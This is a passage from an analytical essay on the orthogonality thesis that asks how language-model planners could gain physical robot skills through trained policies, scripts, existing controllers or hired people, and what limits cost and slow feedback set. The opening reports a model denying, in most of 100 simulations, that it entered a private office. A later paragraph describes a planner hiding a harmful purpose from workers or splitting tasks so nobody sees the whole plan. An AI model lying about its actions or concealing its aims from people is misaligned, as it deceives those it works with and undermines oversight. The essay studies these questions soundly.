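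Missing perception cannot explain everything the researchers found. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Its honesty in written scenarios did not fully carry over to the robot. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, they suggest that a developer who wants a particular goal to govern a robot's behaviour may have to train for it in that setting. The formula above omits this training, which would instil the goal and be separate from training the robot to achieve it.

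### Acquiring a skill as a step in a plan

A planner that lacks a skill can plan to acquire it. Defenders of orthogonality have good reason to expect this, because Bostrom argues in the paper that formulates the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, including better cognition, better technology and more resources. Motor skills look like another example, since a machine could practise them without valuing practice for its own sake, just as a cyclist can.

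The most direct route is to train a policy. Berman and colleagues tried this with legged robots, giving each model four hours, a graphics processor and control of the reward, the training environment and the network. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview consistently trained the best policies. The more advanced models did reasonably well at getting the four-legged Go2 to stand up, but every model failed with the humanoid G1. Skild's engineers got the same type of humanoid to play football after simulated practice, so training a policy can work on such a robot, but the models could not do it in four hours.

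Later agents have trained policies for real robots in under an hour, after people set up the task and a way to reset it. Fine-tuning a general robot model can also be quick, but it requires the planner to find someone to give demonstrations.

GEN-1.5 offers a partial way round this. Generalist recorded a task in a simulator, put the recording in the model's memory as its only example, and had a real robot do the task. The model had not practised the task anywhere, and its pretraining included no simulated data. A script can supply the simulated demonstration, so a planner that writes good scripts could teach a real robot some skills without anybody performing them. So far this works for some short tasks, and the script still has to succeed in the simulator.

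Alternatively, the planner can write a program and run it directly on the robot. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) emphasises that a slow model can thus create a skill that runs without it, although people still had to help during development. This approach can work unevenly. In the second Project Fetch experiment at Anthropic, Claude connected to the robot and wrote a steering program within minutes but could not bring the ball back.

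A planner often won't need to create the skill, because somebody else already has. Policies that make a robot walk are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model needs only access to a competent controller to act capably in the world, and that testing a model on its own will understate what it can do. Their conclusion is probably the best reply to anyone who infers from a chatbot's clumsiness that it could never pursue a physical goal.

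The planner does have to use the controller well. Language models made the trained policy MolmoAct worse at tasks it could already do, while Astra made π0.5 much better at tasks it had done poorly. Knowing when to leave a policy alone is a separate skill, but it would help with almost any goal, so its training belongs in S.

A planner can hire people to do physical work, and they are more versatile than any machine. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and people did the physical work. They already knew how to carry boxes and open doors, so Claude did not have to demonstrate anything. The biology trial shows the limits of relying on people in this way. Novices who had handled objects since childhood still failed at assembling DNA, in many cases because they had started with a plan that could not have worked.

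Relying on people also makes the difficulty depend on the final goal in a way that training robots does not. Staff will restock a shop for ordinary wages, but many would refuse to help with a plan they thought harmful. A planner could hide its purpose and risk discovery, or divide the work so that nobody saw the whole plan, but an agent with a popular goal would not face these difficulties. They arise from needing people's cooperation and are not evidence of how hard the skill is to learn.

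Money also limits every route. Playground reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a real-robot benchmark, at about $115 and 30 minutes per completed task. Since these figures include the failures, each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. At $115 per completed task, a planner with a budget would do better to pay a person to do the work. Playground calculates that this cost could fall to about $12 within a year if progress since September continues, solely because the model would fail less often.

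All these routes assume that the planner can detect that it lacks the skill. In Anthropic's trials with the real Go2, older models sometimes reported getting nearer to a table while the robot was walking away from it. Every model tested failed to steer the robot once round the office corridors, in some cases because it treated a corner as already turned when it wasn't. A planner that misjudges its performance in this way has no reason to seek more training. Noticing failure is useful for nearly every goal, so developers have a strong incentive to train models to do it, but current models still do it badly, both on long desk tasks and with robots.

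### Where no route is cheap

An agent cannot use delegation to satisfy a goal that requires its own performance. If its final goal is for a shirt to be folded, it can pay a laundry, but that won't work if the goal is to fold the shirt itself. Winning a table-tennis match in person also requires the agent's own performance, and a language model that takes several seconds per movement cannot do it.

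Whether training a policy would count as the language model acquiring the skill depends partly on what is considered part of the model. A network that the model trained and attached to itself might be as much a part of it as a cyclist's reflexes are of the cyclist. The case would be weaker for a separate robot that it rented. Few of the goals that people worry about in AI systems require the agent to have the skill itself. If the goal is to make paperclips or acquire money, only the result matters, and it makes no difference who or what does the physical work.

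Skills with slow or scarce feedback are a more serious problem. An hour of recordings can hold 120 box folds. If learning to keep a delicate cell line alive also took 120 attempts, and each took two weeks to show a result, the practice would take more than four and a half years. A faster planner could design each attempt better, but the cells would not grow faster. Running 20 cultures at once would shorten the practice to 12 weeks, if the learner did not need each result before starting the next attempt. The Glasgow physicists faced a milder form of this problem when they spent days adjusting their sapphire crystal.

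This is worse for rare skills because few recordings of them exist. Half a million hours of recorded work will include many cardboard boxes but probably no sapphire crystals on greased threads. For such skills, the shared training provides general abilities, such as holding a thread, and m has to cover the rest.

Simulation removes the wait for some tasks, and engineers can now simulate more than walking and ball games. Docca describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. A list of tasks that nobody can simulate will therefore go out of date, but for now it includes the greased thread, cell culture and helping somebody into a coat.

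These difficulties limit a goal only if every workable plan runs into them, which is why the formula takes the minimum over plans. Generalist quotes the psychologist William James's description of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and its robot did this on a small scale when it switched from sweeping to using a dustpan. Generalist searched almost 1.9 million scenes and found nothing closely resembling this in the pretraining data. That makes it less likely that the robot was just repeating something from its training, although a search by description could have missed a similar scene.

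Likewise, an agent that could not learn to suspend sapphire might try a different mirror material if it wanted a better gravitational-wave detector, but it would have fewer alternatives if it wanted the sapphire measurement itself.

### Which versions of the thesis this affects

Nothing here counts against the claims that Bostrom and Armstrong make about possible agents. A high m means that a capable agent with a certain goal is hard to produce, not that it is impossible. The weak form on Arbital, that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it, is also unaffected.

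The strong form is more relevant to these results because it concerns efficiency. The cost model is consistent with it as long as m depends only on the skill and not on why the agent wants that skill. A final goal that was clearly harder to pursue as an end than as a means would be evidence against the strong form, but none of the robots or computer-use agents provides such a case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' results come closest, but they show that training for honest and harmless behaviour may not carry over to a robot. The strong form does not imply that a goal instilled in one setting will govern behaviour in another.

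*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* is right that the body matters to performance, but in some cases a model can change bodies with little new training. π0.7 folded shirts with arms on which it had never practised folding, and Dream-1 needs no data from many two-armed robots. These results are for arms with simple grippers and do not extend to legs or hands with several fingers.

Millidge's position is stronger because it concerns the resources generality requires, not whether generality is possible. Generality does require a lot of resources at the start, so specialising is sensible for anyone with only a few tasks. But the case for specialising weakens as tasks share more patterns, and tasks that involve handling ordinary objects seem to share many.

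The evidence does weaken the inference that a system with great ability at some things would need only a new objective to be equally able at everything else. In Playground's comparison, Google's models rose from the 64th to the 84th percentile in coding between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, but gained only 70 points at controlling robots. OpenAI's models rose from the 79th to the 86th percentile between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and gained 317 points at controlling robots. Someone who knew only the coding gains would probably have misjudged which company's models had improved more at controlling robots.

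The cases bear differently on the bolder claim that all pairings of intelligence and motive are about equally likely. They show that a system's practical abilities reflect what its developers paid to record, simulate and score, though not which motives a capable system is likely to have. Developers will mostly pay for tasks that customers want done, so the machines people actually build will probably be good at handling boxes and laundry long before they are good at greasing a thread.
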